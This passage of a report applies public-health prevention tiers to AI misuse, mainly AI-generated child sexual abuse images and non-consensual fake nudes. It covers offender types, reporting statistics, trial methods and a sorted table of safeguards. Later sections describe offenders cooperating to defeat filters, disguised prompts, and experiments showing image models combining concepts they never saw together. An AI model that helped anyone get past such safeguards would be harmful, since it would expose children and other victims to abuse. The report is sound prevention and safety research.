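# Applying the public-health prevention tiers to AI misuse

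## The prevention tiers and the kinds of AI misuse

Public-health workers sort preventive measures into tiers by timing. Primary prevention comes before a disease starts, secondary prevention at its first signs, and tertiary prevention after it has done damage. Programmes against sexual violence had adopted the tiers by the early 2000s, and the tiers suit AI misuse for much the same reason: the work is scattered. A company builds its image generator so that it won't undress a photograph of a real girl, a counsellor talks to a man frightened by what he has begun to look for online, and a hotline gets a fake nude removed from a website. These are all forms of prevention, but they reach different people at different times, and anyone choosing which to fund needs a common way to describe them.

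### Two ways to sort prevention

Persuading people not to take up smoking is primary prevention of heart disease. Finding and treating narrowed arteries in a patient who feels well is secondary prevention. Giving drugs and rehabilitation after a heart attack, to limit the damage and avert another, is tertiary prevention. In *Reducing Risks for Mental Disorders* (1994), the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body on health, defines primary prevention as reducing the number of new cases, secondary prevention as reducing the number of established cases, and tertiary prevention as reducing the disability that follows.

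Sources disagree about who invented the scheme. *What is prevention in health?*, an explainer from the King's Fund, a British health think tank, says that people often credit Hugh Leavell and Gurney Clark, two public-health doctors whose textbook first came out in 1953 and reached its third edition as *Preventive medicine for the doctor in his community* (1965). The Institute of Medicine credits the Commission on Chronic Illness, an American body that published its findings in 1957.

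Robert Gordon, an official at the US National Institutes of Health, thought the scheme had outlived its usefulness (*An Operational Classification of Disease Prevention*, 1983). He pointed out that the line between primary and secondary prevention depends on knowing when a disease begins, which nobody knows for chronic illness. A heart attack could be said to start with the first pain or with the first damage to the artery wall, perhaps in youth. The King's Fund describes the same problem forty years later. High blood pressure can count as a risk factor for heart disease or as an early stage of it, and a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, is primary prevention for one patient and secondary for another. Gordon also disliked the terms because they sound like ranks. He worried that lay people with power over programmes would take "secondary" to mean second-rate, when a measure for a small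 high-risk group is often the best one available.

So he sorted measures by who should receive them. Universal measures are good for everybody, like a sensible diet or not smoking. Selective measures are for groups whose risk is above average because of age, sex, occupation or some other evident trait. Cholesterol tests for people whose parents had heart attacks young might be one example. Indicated measures are for individuals found on examination to have a warning sign of their own, such as blood pressure high enough to justify a drug.

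The width of each group depends on the balance of benefit against cost and risk. Blood pressure drugs cost money and have side effects, so doctors keep them for people with a bad reading. If the drugs were free and harmless, doctors following Gordon's logic would give them to whole groups and eventually to everyone. The same logic applies to AI. Blocking an image tool from making sexual pictures of children barely affects honest users, so the block can apply to everyone, whereas closing someone's account or calling the police needs strong evidence about that particular person.

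The King's Fund cites the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's "prevention paradox", in which a measure can do almost nothing for any one person and still prevent a great many cases across a population. However, the Institute of Medicine notes that a measure that is cheap per person can be very expensive in total, as a course for every couple about to marry would be.

The Institute of Medicine adapted Gordon's scheme for mental disorders. Gordon's indicated measures were for people with no symptoms, but the Institute extended them to people with early, mild symptoms. It also complained that writers were treating universal as another word for primary and indicated as another word for secondary. The complaint is fair, because a measure's timing and its audience are separate facts, and describing it properly takes both labels. For example, a lesson on fake nudes that every pupil attends is universal,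 but some pupils will already have made one, and for them the lesson comes too late to be primary prevention.

### Putting an act in the place of the disease

In AI misuse, the thing to prevent is a person's harmful act. Primary prevention comes before a person has attempted the act, secondary prevention comes when a person shows risk or has made a first attempt, and tertiary prevention comes after harm, to limit the damage and prevent repetition. Universal measures apply to every user, selective measures to groups at higher risk, and indicated measures to individuals who already show warning signs.

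When the "disease" is an act, the relevant kind of prevention is perpetration prevention, which means stopping people from committing abuse. Much of the work called prevention falls outside this definition or only partly fits it. For example, lessons that teach children to guard their photographs protect possible victims.

The sexual-violence field uses some of the same terms differently. *Sexual Violence Prevention* (2004), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), uses "secondary" for the immediate response after an assault and "indicated" for work with people who have already committed or suffered violence. It concedes that sorting by timing is "a less than perfect fit" for violence. Therapy for a man who has never offended but fears he might is secondary and indicated prevention in this report, but under the CDC's labels it would be primary prevention for a selected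 group. *Preventable, not inevitable*, a framework for online child abuse from the international coalition WeProtect Global Alliance, is closer to this report's usage because it classes warning pop-ups and early help for people at risk of causing harm as secondary prevention.

The convention suits AI because a company that runs a chatbot or an image tool often sees the request and almost never sees the victim. But Gordon's question about when a disease begins still arises in a new form. A boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate and sends it around the school has committed two acts. Someone who persuades him to delete the picture before he sends it has prevented the sending but not the making.

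### What counts as misuse

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to harm others. Much of the literature defines it more broadly. *Emerging threats in AI* (2026), a review of earlier lists of AI risks, sorts misuse into nine domains, including biased decisions, unreliable systems and environmental damage, which can all occur without anyone intending harm. Prevention tiers built around a person's act can do little about these problems, because there is no person to deter or help.

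Five families of misuse remain. The first, sexual images, covers child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including material made or altered with AI, and sexual images of a person made or shared without consent (non-consensual intimate images). Fraud includes cloned voices, false identities and phishing, which uses messages to trick people into handing over passwords or money. In computer intrusion, the user wants help breaking into systems. Violence includes threats, stalking and the planning of attacks. Weapons are the rarest family and potentially the worst. *Emerging threats in AI* cites a useful distinction about biology here: language models let more people attempt harm, while specialised design tools increase the damage an expert could do.

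The families overlap. In financial sextortion, an offender threatens to publish a sexual image unless the victim pays. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children's *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025) reports that offenders increasingly use AI to make the image from a child's face in a public post. Such cases belong to the first family because of the image and to the second because the motive is money. A programme that treats the offender's sexual interest would not address that motive.

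### Three kinds of user

Users can be roughly divided into three groups by what drives them. The first is opportunists, who had no settled plan to hurt anyone but found an easy tool. They are often teenagers who target a classmate. NCMEC describes fake nudes in high schools as "often done as a prank", with devastating effects on the students depicted, who are mostly female. In *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) write that adolescents who do this frequently don't grasp the consequences, and cite a survey by the child-safety organisation Thorn in which one minor in ten knew of peers who had made such images of other children.

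A second kind of user feels drawn to offending and is in conflict about it. The best evidence that such people exist in useful numbers comes from trials that recruited them. *Predictive Ability of the Sexual Child Molestation Risk Assessment (SChiMRA+)* (McMahan, Luke and colleagues, 2026) analyses data on 160 anonymous people whom a Swedish-led team found on hidden websites. All had viewed CSAM in the past week and wanted help to stop. The paper also reports, from earlier research, that people who only use such material tend to be less antisocial and to have more empathy with victims than people who abuse children in person.

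Committed offenders want to keep offending. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe offenders who cooperate to defeat safeguards, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe a trade in custom orders. Some of these offenders know their victims. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* records more than 275 direct victims of AI-made CSAM for 2024 and 2025, and many of them had an offender who was part of their lives and had direct access to them.

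Nobody knows what proportion of users falls into each group. The division is better grounded for sexual images than for the other families, where the conflicted user in particular is mostly a guess. People also move between groups, as when a boy who gets away with a prank does it again for money or status.

### Why offences happen

Routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson set out in 1979, explains crime with almost no reference to the offender's psychology. It holds that a crime happens when a person willing to commit it meets a suitable target at a place and time with no capable guardian present. Cohen and Felson wanted to explain why American crime rose in the decades after the Second World War even as living standards improved. They attributed the rise to changes in daily life. More people spent the day away from home, and houses held more goods worth stealing, so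 burglary could grow even if the number of would-be burglars did not.

AI similarly changes the supply of targets. Someone who wanted a sexual image of a particular child once had to find one or coerce the child into making one. Now an ordinary photograph is enough. *UNICEF Urges Action to Protect Children from AI-Generated Sexual Content* (Buechner, 2026) says the violation can happen without the child "ever sending a message". Guardians are also scarcer. A teacher can watch a corridor, and a provider can watch requests to its own service, but neither can see a model that runs on someone's own computer.

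In the psychologist Michael Seto's motivation-facilitation model, the motives for offending are a sexual interest in children, a very high sex drive, or an intense drive to find new partners. Whether someone acts on a motive depends on opportunity and on facilitators, which can be lasting traits, such as antisocial tendencies or poor self-control, or passing states, such as drunkenness or low mood. *Fantasy Sexual Material Use by People with Attractions to Children* stresses that an attraction alone therefore does not produce an offence. For this reason, researchers try to measure interest and behaviour separately. For example, the survey behind *Examining Attitudes Conducive to Technology-Facilitated Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* had separate questions about attraction and about what respondents had done.

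Ó Ciardha and colleagues apply the model to AI and classify it as both a facilitator and an opportunity. It is a facilitator because AI images may wear down a person's inhibitions by making abuse seem normal, and an opportunity because the tools are easy to reach and feel anonymous. The opportunity claim is hard to dispute. The facilitator claim rests on theory and on older research on other material, and it could be true of only some users.

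The two accounts mostly agree, since both hold that misuse requires an opportunity, but they differ on what happens when that opportunity is removed. Someone with a weak motive, as in most pranks, may well give up after a blocked request. If the motive is strong, the person may switch to another system or method, which criminologists call displacement. The value of a safeguard on any one AI system depends on how much displacement occurs, and neither theory includes an estimate of that.

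The motivation-facilitation model needs adapting for fraud or weapons, because the motives it lists are sexual. Money, grievance and ideology would have to replace them. Routine activity theory, which began with burglary, needs less adjustment.

### How much of it there is

Sexual images of children are the only kind of AI misuse with anything like regular counts, and those counts are easy to misread. The best-known number comes from NCMEC's CyberTipline, which receives reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from the public and from companies. US law requires companies to report what they become aware of. NCMEC announced in September 2025 that reports with an AI connection rose from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025. Kale and colleagues compare the 2025 figure with "7,000 reports in 2023-2024", which presents a half-year figure as a two-year total.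 NCMEC's annual totals are 4,700 for 2023 and 67,000 for 2024.

Most of the jump had nothing to do with users. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, went through the numbers in January 2026 after a Bloomberg investigation. Her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* cites The New York Times's count of 485,000 AI-related reports from companies in the first half of 2025, and attributes 380,000 of them, or 78%, to Amazon. Amazon had been comparing the digital fingerprint, or hash, of each file in its model training data with a list of known abuse images. None of the 380,000 reports concerned an AI-generated image. Amazon had also set its matching threshold so loosely that, by its own account, a high percentage of the matches were false.

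Take Amazon out and the remainder for that half-year is about 105,000 on the newspaper's total, or about 60,000 on NCMEC's. That is still roughly nine to fifteen times the figure for the first half of 2024. NCMEC has since broken down the whole of 2025, when AI-related reports reached 1.5 million:

| What the report recorded | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
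| Other companies' finds in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users who engaged with or altered an abuse file through AI, with no text prompt in the report | over 145,000 |
| Users who tried to generate CSAM by uploading a file and writing a prompt | over 30,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | over 3,000 |
| Some AI connection, too little information to say what | over 133,000 |

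The three rows about users and abuse files add up to the 182,000 reports that NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* attributes to offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate such material. That is about an eighth of the headline total, and it is the relevant figure for misuse. It also suggests that Pfefferkorn was too relaxed in concluding in January that reports of AI-generated CSAM are "very low-volume", though she was right about the half-year scare. The figure for other companies' training data is also hard to reconcile with the Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), which quoted an NCMEC official as saying that Amazon's peers had together made only "a handful of reports".

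Even the 182,000 figure counts reports, and one user can trigger many. Companies that search more thoroughly also file more. Changes in the law affect the totals too. Reports of child sex trafficking rose from 5,976 to 62,891 between the same two half-years, mainly because Congress had made such reports compulsory. Companies also fail to identify much of the AI-generated material they report. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff classed more than 158,000 reported files as AI-generated, while the companies had marked just over 11,000.

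The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images and works to remove them, found more AI-made images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (IWF, 2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the numbers as 6,310 and 4,512, respectively. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts had recorded age and sex. The true total must be larger by some unknown amount, because these figures include only images that the IWF identified.

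Surveys can find victims whom no company or hotline has noticed. Buechner reports on a UNICEF-supported study in 11 countries, which estimated that at least 1.2 million children had their pictures turned into sexual fakes in one year. In some of those countries, one child in 25 was affected. For the United States, Kale and colleagues cite Thorn's finding that one teenager in 17 reported being the victim of a deepfake nude. Surveys could undercount or overcount victims, since a child may not know that a fake exists or may wrongly suspect one, but numbers this large suggest that the problem is not confined to a few committed offenders.

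Surveys of offenders are older and broader. *Distinguishing Pedohebephebophilic Actors and Non-Actors* cites population studies in Germany and Czechia that each estimated that 2.4% of people use CSAM of any kind. Comparable figures for other kinds of misuse are much weaker. *Emerging threats in AI* reproduces a worldwide count of AI incidents that rose from 441 in 2019 to 7,979 in 2024, but the count includes accidents as well as deliberate harm and doesn't show how many people set out to defraud or attack anyone.

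### How to read a trial

None of these counts shows whether a preventive measure works. Reports can rise because abuse has spread or because detection has improved, and they can fall because a programme succeeded or because offenders moved elsewhere. The standard remedy is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to receive the measure or not. The two groups then differ at the start only by chance, so a later difference too large to be due to chance is evidence that the measure had an effect. The comparison group often gets a placebo, such as a dummy pill or a sham course of therapy.

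Some measures can't be limited to selected individuals. If a teacher gives a lesson on fake nudes to half a class, the other half will soon hear about it. Researchers therefore use cluster trials, which randomly assign whole schools or towns. Pupils at the same school resemble each other, so each extra pupil adds less information than an independent one would. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pupils per school and ρ (rho) measures how alike they are. With 60 schools of 100 pupils and a modest ρ of 0.02, the divisor is 2.98, so the 6,000 pupils provide about as much information as 2,000 independent ones.

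Many trials report their results as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 10 pupils in 100 go on to make a fake nude at ordinary schools, and 5 in 100 at schools with a new lesson. The odds are 10/90 and 5/95, or about 0.11 and 0.05, and the odds ratio is 0.47. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so if the margin of error includes 1, the trial has not ruled out that the lesson does nothing. For rare events, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of risks, which is one half in this example. For common events, it makes the effect look larger. A fall from 60% to 40% cuts the risk by a third, but the odds ratio is 0.44.

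Police records miss most offences, so trials in this field usually rely on participants' own reports of what they have done. McMahan and colleagues used a self-report questionnaire that covers the past seven days and how likely a person would be to act if there were no consequences. People may lie out of shame or fear of prosecution. Anonymity helps with the fear, but not with the wish to please a therapist, and treated participants may have learned which answers sound like progress.

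Prevent It, the therapy trial behind part of that study, tried to handle the problem by asking participants to rate their own truthfulness. At the start, the average ratings were above 9 out of 10, which is only partly reassuring because the ratings are also self-reports. The number of people who answered the question fell from 151 before treatment to 39 at the follow-up four weeks after it ended. This loss of participants, called dropout, can make a programme look better than it is if the people who relapse are also the ones who stop answering.

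## Sorting today's safeguards and counting the effort

Trials usually test one measure at a time, so anyone who runs or funds a whole programme first needs to know which measures it contains and what each one is for. They can learn most of this by naming the harmful act, listing the safeguards, and asking whom each one acts on, when it acts and what it changes.

Naming the act matters because the tiers depend on it, as they did for the boy who made a fake nude and then sent it around the school. The list should also separate the measures that make up a company's "safety system", since there are usually several. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a typical combination: a model trained to behave safely, filters on what users type, filters on what the model produces, and monitoring of content. These act at different moments, so each needs its own line.

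The universal, selective and indicated labels, with victims added, are enough for "whom". "When" means the moment in the person's conduct. Engineers often define timing differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts technical safeguards by whether developers apply them while building a model, while running it or afterwards. A company can use these categories to plan when to do the work, but they don't show whether the user has tried anything yet. "What it changes" is the person's motive, the opportunity to act, or the damage.

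### Fifteen safeguards, sorted

In the table, the act is making a sexual image of a child, or of an adult who has not agreed to it. Several of the technical entries come from the list of current practice in Kale and colleagues. The last two columns give each entry's tier under two different rules, explained in the next part.

| Safeguard | Whom it acts on | When | What it changes | Tier, counting people who try | Tier, counting harms |
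|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Every user | Before anyone asks | Opportunity | Primary | Primary |
| Age or identity checks | Everyone who signs up | Before use | Opportunity, some motive | Primary | Primary |
| Removing apps built for abuse from app stores | Would-be users | Before they have the tool | Opportunity | Primary | Primary |
| School lessons on fake nudes | All pupils | Before most have tried | Motive | Primary | Primary |
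| Threat of punishment in criminal law | Everyone who knows the law | Before the act | Motive | Primary | Primary |
| Refusals by the model | Anyone who asks | At the request | Opportunity | Secondary | Primary |
| Input filters | Anyone who asks | At the request | Opportunity | Secondary | Primary |
| Output filters | Anyone whose request got through | Before the user sees the result | Opportunity | Secondary | Primary |
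| Warning messages | Someone who has just tried | At the attempt | Motive | Secondary | Primary |
| Helplines and anonymous therapy | People worried about their own behaviour | Ideally before a first offence | Motive | Secondary | Primary |
| Bans after blocked requests | Someone who keeps trying | After several attempts | Opportunity | Secondary | Primary |
| Reports to police about abuse images | Someone who has such an image | After harm | Opportunity, through arrest | Tertiary | Tertiary |
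| Prosecution and sentence | A convicted offender | After harm | Motive and opportunity | Tertiary | Tertiary |
| Image removal | Sites that host the image | After harm | Damage | Tertiary | Tertiary |
| Victim support | The person in the image | After harm | Damage | Tertiary | Tertiary |

Several entries are harder to classify in practice. Identity checks remove an opportunity, but they also make users easier to trace, which may weaken the motive. Helplines reach some people too late to count as secondary prevention. Participants in the Prevent It trial, for example, were already using CSAM when they joined, so therapy aimed at stopping that use was tertiary prevention.

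Criminal law takes up two rows because researchers place it at opposite ends of their frameworks. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes a "Misuse Chain" with three links: someone gets the capabilities they need, the misuse does harm by some route, and others respond. It puts sanctions in the last link. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) has three stages, avoidance, defence and remedy, and puts the credible threat of punishment in the first because the threat discourages misuse before anyone commits it. Both are right about different parts of the law, since a statute can deter people before they offend, while a prison sentence follows an offence.

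Anderljung and Hazell also point out that an early measure can take effect late. A provider that makes its output traceable does so when the model writes the text, but the benefit comes when police arrive with a warrant. Such measures are best sorted by when they affect the offender or the victim, with a note of when the company has to do the work.

### Where a refusal belongs

Six rows change tier depending on the counting rule. Of these, refusals are the most worth debating, because they are the most familiar AI safeguard and the easiest to count.

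People who would call a refusal primary prevention judge it by its effect on the victim. When an image generator declines to make a sexual picture of a child, no picture exists for anyone to find, remove or live with. Doctors likewise call vaccination primary prevention because it prevents the disease, even though a vaccine works after the virus has entered the body. Anderljung and Hazell take the same approach, placing output filters in the first link of their chain alongside the filtering of training data. They even put account bans there, since a banned user has lost a capability.

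A refusal is also weak evidence about the person who receives it. Anderljung and Hazell report that DALL-E 2, then OpenAI's image generator, refused a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Even with more precise filters, a company that treated every refusal as the early detection of an offender would wrongly flag people who had phrased a request badly.

The argument for classing a refusal as secondary prevention is that someone who deliberately requests a sexual image of a child already has a motive, has picked a target and has acted. The request may be the company's only sign that this person is a risk, and it can lead to a warning, an offer of help or a report. NCMEC's CyberTipline already receives reports about such people. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), a set of policy proposals, recommends that US states make intentional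 prompting prosecutable as an attempt, whether or not a safeguard stopped it.

For perpetration prevention, counting people is better than counting harms, mainly because of displacement. A company that counts harms can report a million blocked requests as a million harms prevented, but that is true only if none of the blocked users got the image elsewhere, which the company normally can't know. A company that counts people has to ask whether they gave up, rephrased the request or left for another service, and each of those calls for a different response.

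The harms rule does fit the pranksters who give up after one refusal. Some people also never make such requests because they have heard that a service refuses them. This is primary prevention under either rule, though no log records it.

The choice makes a large difference to the totals. If we count people who try, the table has five primary measures, six secondary and four tertiary. Moving only the three blocking measures to primary changes the split to eight, three and four. But warnings, helplines and bans after blocked requests also act before anyone has made an image, so applying the harms rule consistently means moving them too. That leaves eleven primary measures, no secondary ones and four tertiary. The same programme can therefore look evenly spread or appear to have nearly three quarters of its measures in primary prevention, so a published breakdown by tier means little unless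 it states the rule used.

### Published frameworks that use stages

WeProtect Global Alliance launched the framework closest to the public-health original in December 2025, for online child sexual exploitation. Its tiers are called "proactively protect", "detect and disrupt" and "support and respond", and each covers four strands of work: children's participation, community education, digital safety, and law. Every tier includes perpetration prevention. In the primary tier, lessons should reflect where children would turn for help if their own thoughts or behaviour worried them. The secondary tier includes early help for adults and children at risk of causing harm. The tertiary tier includes rehabilitation for children who have hurt others, with a preference for keeping them out of detention.

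The framework doesn't mention refusals, and they could fit in either of two tiers. "Safety by Design", or building protection into a product from the start, is primary prevention. Real-time tools that detect and disrupt harmful content and behaviour are secondary. An engineer could defend either choice, so two companies could follow the framework faithfully and publish figures that nobody can compare.

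Forbes, Hua and Brimble (2025), in *A Safety by Design Governance Approach to Addressing AI-Facilitated Online Harms*, cover a wider range of misuse, including scams, disinformation and extremist propaganda. Their "Prepare-Curb-Respond" framework begins with public education that makes people less susceptible to online harm. "Curb" covers content filters and watermarks that trace where an image came from, and "Respond" covers crisis counselling, complaints and removal orders. Filters fall in the middle stage mainly because the framework moves from people to technology and back to people, and less because they act when a user attempts misuse.

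They illustrate it with Fiji, which has distributed over 60,000 booklets on online safety, set up a task force on scams and begun reviewing its online safety law. Forbes and colleagues warn policymakers not to neglect users as perpetrators, but as these examples show, the "Prepare" stage mostly equips people to avoid becoming victims. A man frightened by his own behaviour would find no help at any stage, unless he counts as needing crisis counselling.

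OpenAI's April 2026 proposals are a policy programme and have no tiers, although they describe action across the "full harm lifecycle". According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint*, the company drew on feedback from NCMEC, Thorn and a group of state attorneys general. The blueprint's three priorities are updating state laws, improving companies' reports to NCMEC, and building safeguards into AI systems. It also uses both counting rules. The part on law treats a blocked prompt as an attempt, and the part on design aims to interrupt such attempts before harm occurs. These positions are consistent, but a reader could quote the blueprint to support labelling it either primary or secondary.

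### Counting measures, laws and recommendations

No public inventory sorts AI safeguards by prevention tier, so any measure of where effort goes has to rely on counts made for other purposes. The most detailed is in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), by Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, mostly researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. It covers 831 measures against AI risk, taken from 13 documents by governments, standards bodies and research groups. Of these measures, 36% concern operational processes such as testing, 30% governance, 21% transparency and only 12% technical safeguards.

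Most of the 831 never touch a user. The two largest subcategories are testing and auditing (127 measures) and risk management (125), which may improve every other safeguard but act on the company itself. Seven subcategories could plausibly act on someone who misuses a system, on the tool they would use, or on a victim:

| Subcategory | Measures | Likely tier |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance, including removal of harmful data | 57 | Primary |
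| Access management | 23 | Primary |
| Model safety engineering | 38 | Depends on the rule for refusals |
| Content safety controls | 22 | Depends on the rule for refusals |
| Post-deployment monitoring | 50 | Secondary |
| Incident response and recovery | 30 | Tertiary |
| User rights and recourse | 19 | Tertiary |

Together they make 239 measures, or 29% of the inventory. This overstates the effort against misuse, since much data governance is about privacy and much incident response is about accidents. The dispute over refusals also affects the count of primary prevention measures, which is 80 of the 239 (33%) if refusals and filters are secondary and 140 (59%) if they are primary.

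The inventory has no subcategory for teaching people not to misuse AI or for helping those who fear they will. This is partly because the 13 documents in the sample mainly address organisations that build or deploy the most capable systems, so they list things that companies can do. An earlier draft from July, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), names regulators, buyers of AI and people affected by it as groups whose possible actions still need study. Both versions warn that how often a measure appears does not show how important it is or how many companies use it.

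The count also depends heavily on how finely each document divides its advice. One American and one British government document supplied 373 of the 831 measures, or 45%, while California's failed AI safety bill supplied ten. The MIT team has now mapped a larger sample of more than 1,000 governance documents by risk, actor, industry and stage of AI development, according to *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Adding a prevention tier to that database would be useful and take fairly little work.

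*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) examines 63 laws from 44 US states on AI-made intimate images. Only five explicitly address technology companies, and nearly all the others target individuals who create, request or share the images. Of the five, the California and New York laws deal with reporting or removing images after publication, which is tertiary prevention. The Tennessee and Arkansas laws deal with the tools, which is primary prevention. The fifth, from Texas, makes it an offence for an individual to create such images and mentions developers in an exemption.

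Judging by the number of statutes, the states mostly rely on the threat of punishment. But this count gives equal weight to a law prosecutors use every week and one they have never used, and a single law against abusive tools might do more than dozens against individuals. The tally by Ding and colleagues also stops in early May 2026, on the day Minnesota passed a ban on services that digitally undress people in photographs.

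Among AI companies' documents, OpenAI's blueprint is the most direct statement of priorities to compare with these. It makes fourteen recommendations: four on law, five on reporting and five on the design of AI systems. At least nine are about finding, reporting or prosecuting users, with recommendations on, for instance, what a report should contain, how to bundle reports about the same person and when a human should review a case. One is to refuse prohibited requests, and none concerns school lessons, help for people who fear they will offend, or support for victims.

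OpenAI may still be working in those areas, since the blueprint is addressed to lawmakers and other providers, who have little say over school lessons. Counting its proposals also doesn't measure effort, because one may cost more than the rest combined. Nor can one company's proposals represent the industry, and many companies disclose even less. WeProtect Global Alliance's *Global Threat Assessment 2025 Fact Sheet* (2025) cites a finding that 60% of the 50 largest content-sharing platforms publish nothing about how they address child sexual exploitation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI developers also vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards.

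Research on sexual offending shows a different balance again. *Web-Based Initiatives to Prevent Sexual Offense Perpetration* (Hillert, Haubrock and colleagues, 2024) concludes that most prevention either teaches possible victims to protect themselves or happens inside the criminal justice system, and that help for people at risk of offending is scarce and hard to reach. Yet 14 of the 18 studies of online programmes it covers concern first offences, and only four concern people who have already offended. That split is a sign of what researchers like to study. Many of the 14 involve college students, who are easy to recruit, and two of the student programmes account for two articles each.

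### Counting money

Spending is in principle the best measure of effort, since prisons and helplines can at least both be measured in dollars. But the available figures are American and cover child sexual abuse in general, with no separate figure for AI.

The most quoted comparison comes from Safe Online, a funder of child online safety, according to a WeProtect Global Alliance fact sheet. The United States spends more than $5 billion a year on imprisoning adults convicted of sex crimes against children, over 3,000 times its budget for research on preventing child abuse. That ratio implies a research budget of at most about $1.7 million, a figure that is either out of date or narrowly defined. The CDC's *FY 2026 Operating Plan* has $3 million for preventing child sexual abuse, the same as the year before, which lowers the ratio to roughly 1,700.

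The ratio falls much further, to about 77, if prevention also includes the $61.75 million in the same plan for preventing rape. But this compares prison for crimes against children with prevention that also covers adult victims. Neither ratio includes what states, schools and charities spend. Safe Online alone invested nearly $15 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. That is five times the CDC's line for child sexual abuse, though Safe Online works in many countries.

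The spending on each side of the ratio also serves different purposes. Prison punishes offenders and keeps them away from children while they serve their sentences, so a government would pay for much of it even if prevention worked well. Some prison spending goes to therapy meant to stop reoffending. *Economic Evaluation of Prevention Interventions for Child Sexual Exploitation*, a review of cost studies, found seven on measures for offenders or suspects, four of which evaluated rehabilitation or behavioural therapy in prison. Such therapy is tertiary prevention. Imprisonment itself is partly tertiary prevention and partly punishment, which the tiers were not designed to describe.

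In its *Appropriations Recommendations* (2026), the advocacy group Prevent Child Abuse America instead compares the $3 million with the lifetime economic burden of child sexual abuse, which it puts at $9.3 billion or more. This shows that the problem is expensive, but it compares a lifetime's costs with one year's budget and doesn't indicate how much abuse another million dollars would prevent.

So the exact ratio matters less than its direction, which is the same in every reasonable version. The sums for testing primary prevention are also very small. In July 2026 the CDC (2026) posted a forecast for new research grants to evaluate programmes and policies that might prevent child sexual abuse, or problematic sexual behaviour among young people, before it starts. The maximum award is $400,000, so if the CDC spent its entire $3 million on such grants, it could pay for seven of that size.

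## Making AI tools harder to misuse

A company that runs an image generator can prevent some abuse by limiting what the generator will do, without having to teach, treat or identify anyone. Public-health researchers call this approach means restriction. It makes the tool for a harmful act harder to get or use, whatever the person's motive. Bridge barriers, used to prevent suicide, are another example.

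There is a strong case for putting most of the effort into making AI tools harder to misuse. Restrictions don't depend on changing what people want, so they can stop both a bored teenager and a man who has collected abuse images for years. A change to a hosted service covers every user on the day the company makes it. Restrictions also work on people no programme reaches, because everyone who misuses AI needs a tool to do it. The Prevent It trial depended on people who came forward and wanted to stop, which many offenders never will.

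The obvious worry is displacement, and how much of it occurs depends partly on where someone restricts the tool.

### Training data

Developers can keep known abuse images out of their training data by avoiding websites that host them, comparing files with hash lists and running software that recognises such images. That isn't enough, because a model can draw things it has never seen. In a paper presented at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, Kale and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn call this concept fusion and warn that a model may be able to combine innocent pictures of children with adult pornography.

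Checking whether a particular model can generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is difficult. Developers usually test a safeguard by trying to make the model produce prohibited output (red teaming). But deliberately generating CSAM is a crime in the United States, so developers either test harmless stand-ins or skip the test. Hotlines such as NCMEC are allowed to hold the material but not to generate it. Police are allowed to do both but may lack the money or technical skill. Kale and colleagues support the restrictions and ask lawmakers to create a secure way for vetted institutions to test models.

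In the meantime they ran a harmless version of the experiment with hair colour and glasses. They trained image models on small photographs of celebrities' faces, using 4,000 pictures of blond people without glasses and between 64 and 4,000 pictures of people with glasses and other hair colours. No picture showed a blond person in glasses, but the models still produced some. They appeared in about 0.1% of outputs when the training set included 750 pictures of people with glasses, and in 1.5% when it included 1,000.

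Those figures describe what a model does without much prodding. The team also tried to produce the combination on purpose, this time with black hair. They succeeded 27% of the time with 250 pictures of glasses, about 6% of the training data, and 9% of the time with 64 pictures. A model can therefore look safe in everyday use while a determined user gets the combination much more often. Kale and colleagues also cite work by Ana-Maria Cretu and others, who used glasses as a stand-in for nudity. After that team removed 94% of the pictures of children from the training data, the models could still draw children wearing glasses.

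Hair and glasses are simple traits, and nobody knows the threshold for the real combination. But the results suggest that removing most of the dangerous material may achieve little, and that developers would do better to remove one ingredient almost completely. For a general image generator, the natural choice is adult sexual material. A company that wants to sell adult content gives up that protection and has to rely on safeguards it adds later.

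### Refusals and filters

Refusals and filters are easier to update than training data. A company can improve a filter in days, but it has to train the model again to change the training data.

People disguise their requests, and image models are especially easy to fool. Good filters need examples of what offenders type, and most organisations have none. Kale and colleagues point out that testers' invented prompts may not resemble offenders' behaviour, and that there is no public benchmark for comparing filters. They want companies to use trusted child-safety organisations to share what they see.

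These weaknesses matter most with committed offenders, who have time to try again. A filter that a patient expert can beat may still stop nearly every prankster, so a single success rate means little unless the tester also states who was trying to get past the filter.

### The supply chain behind intimate images

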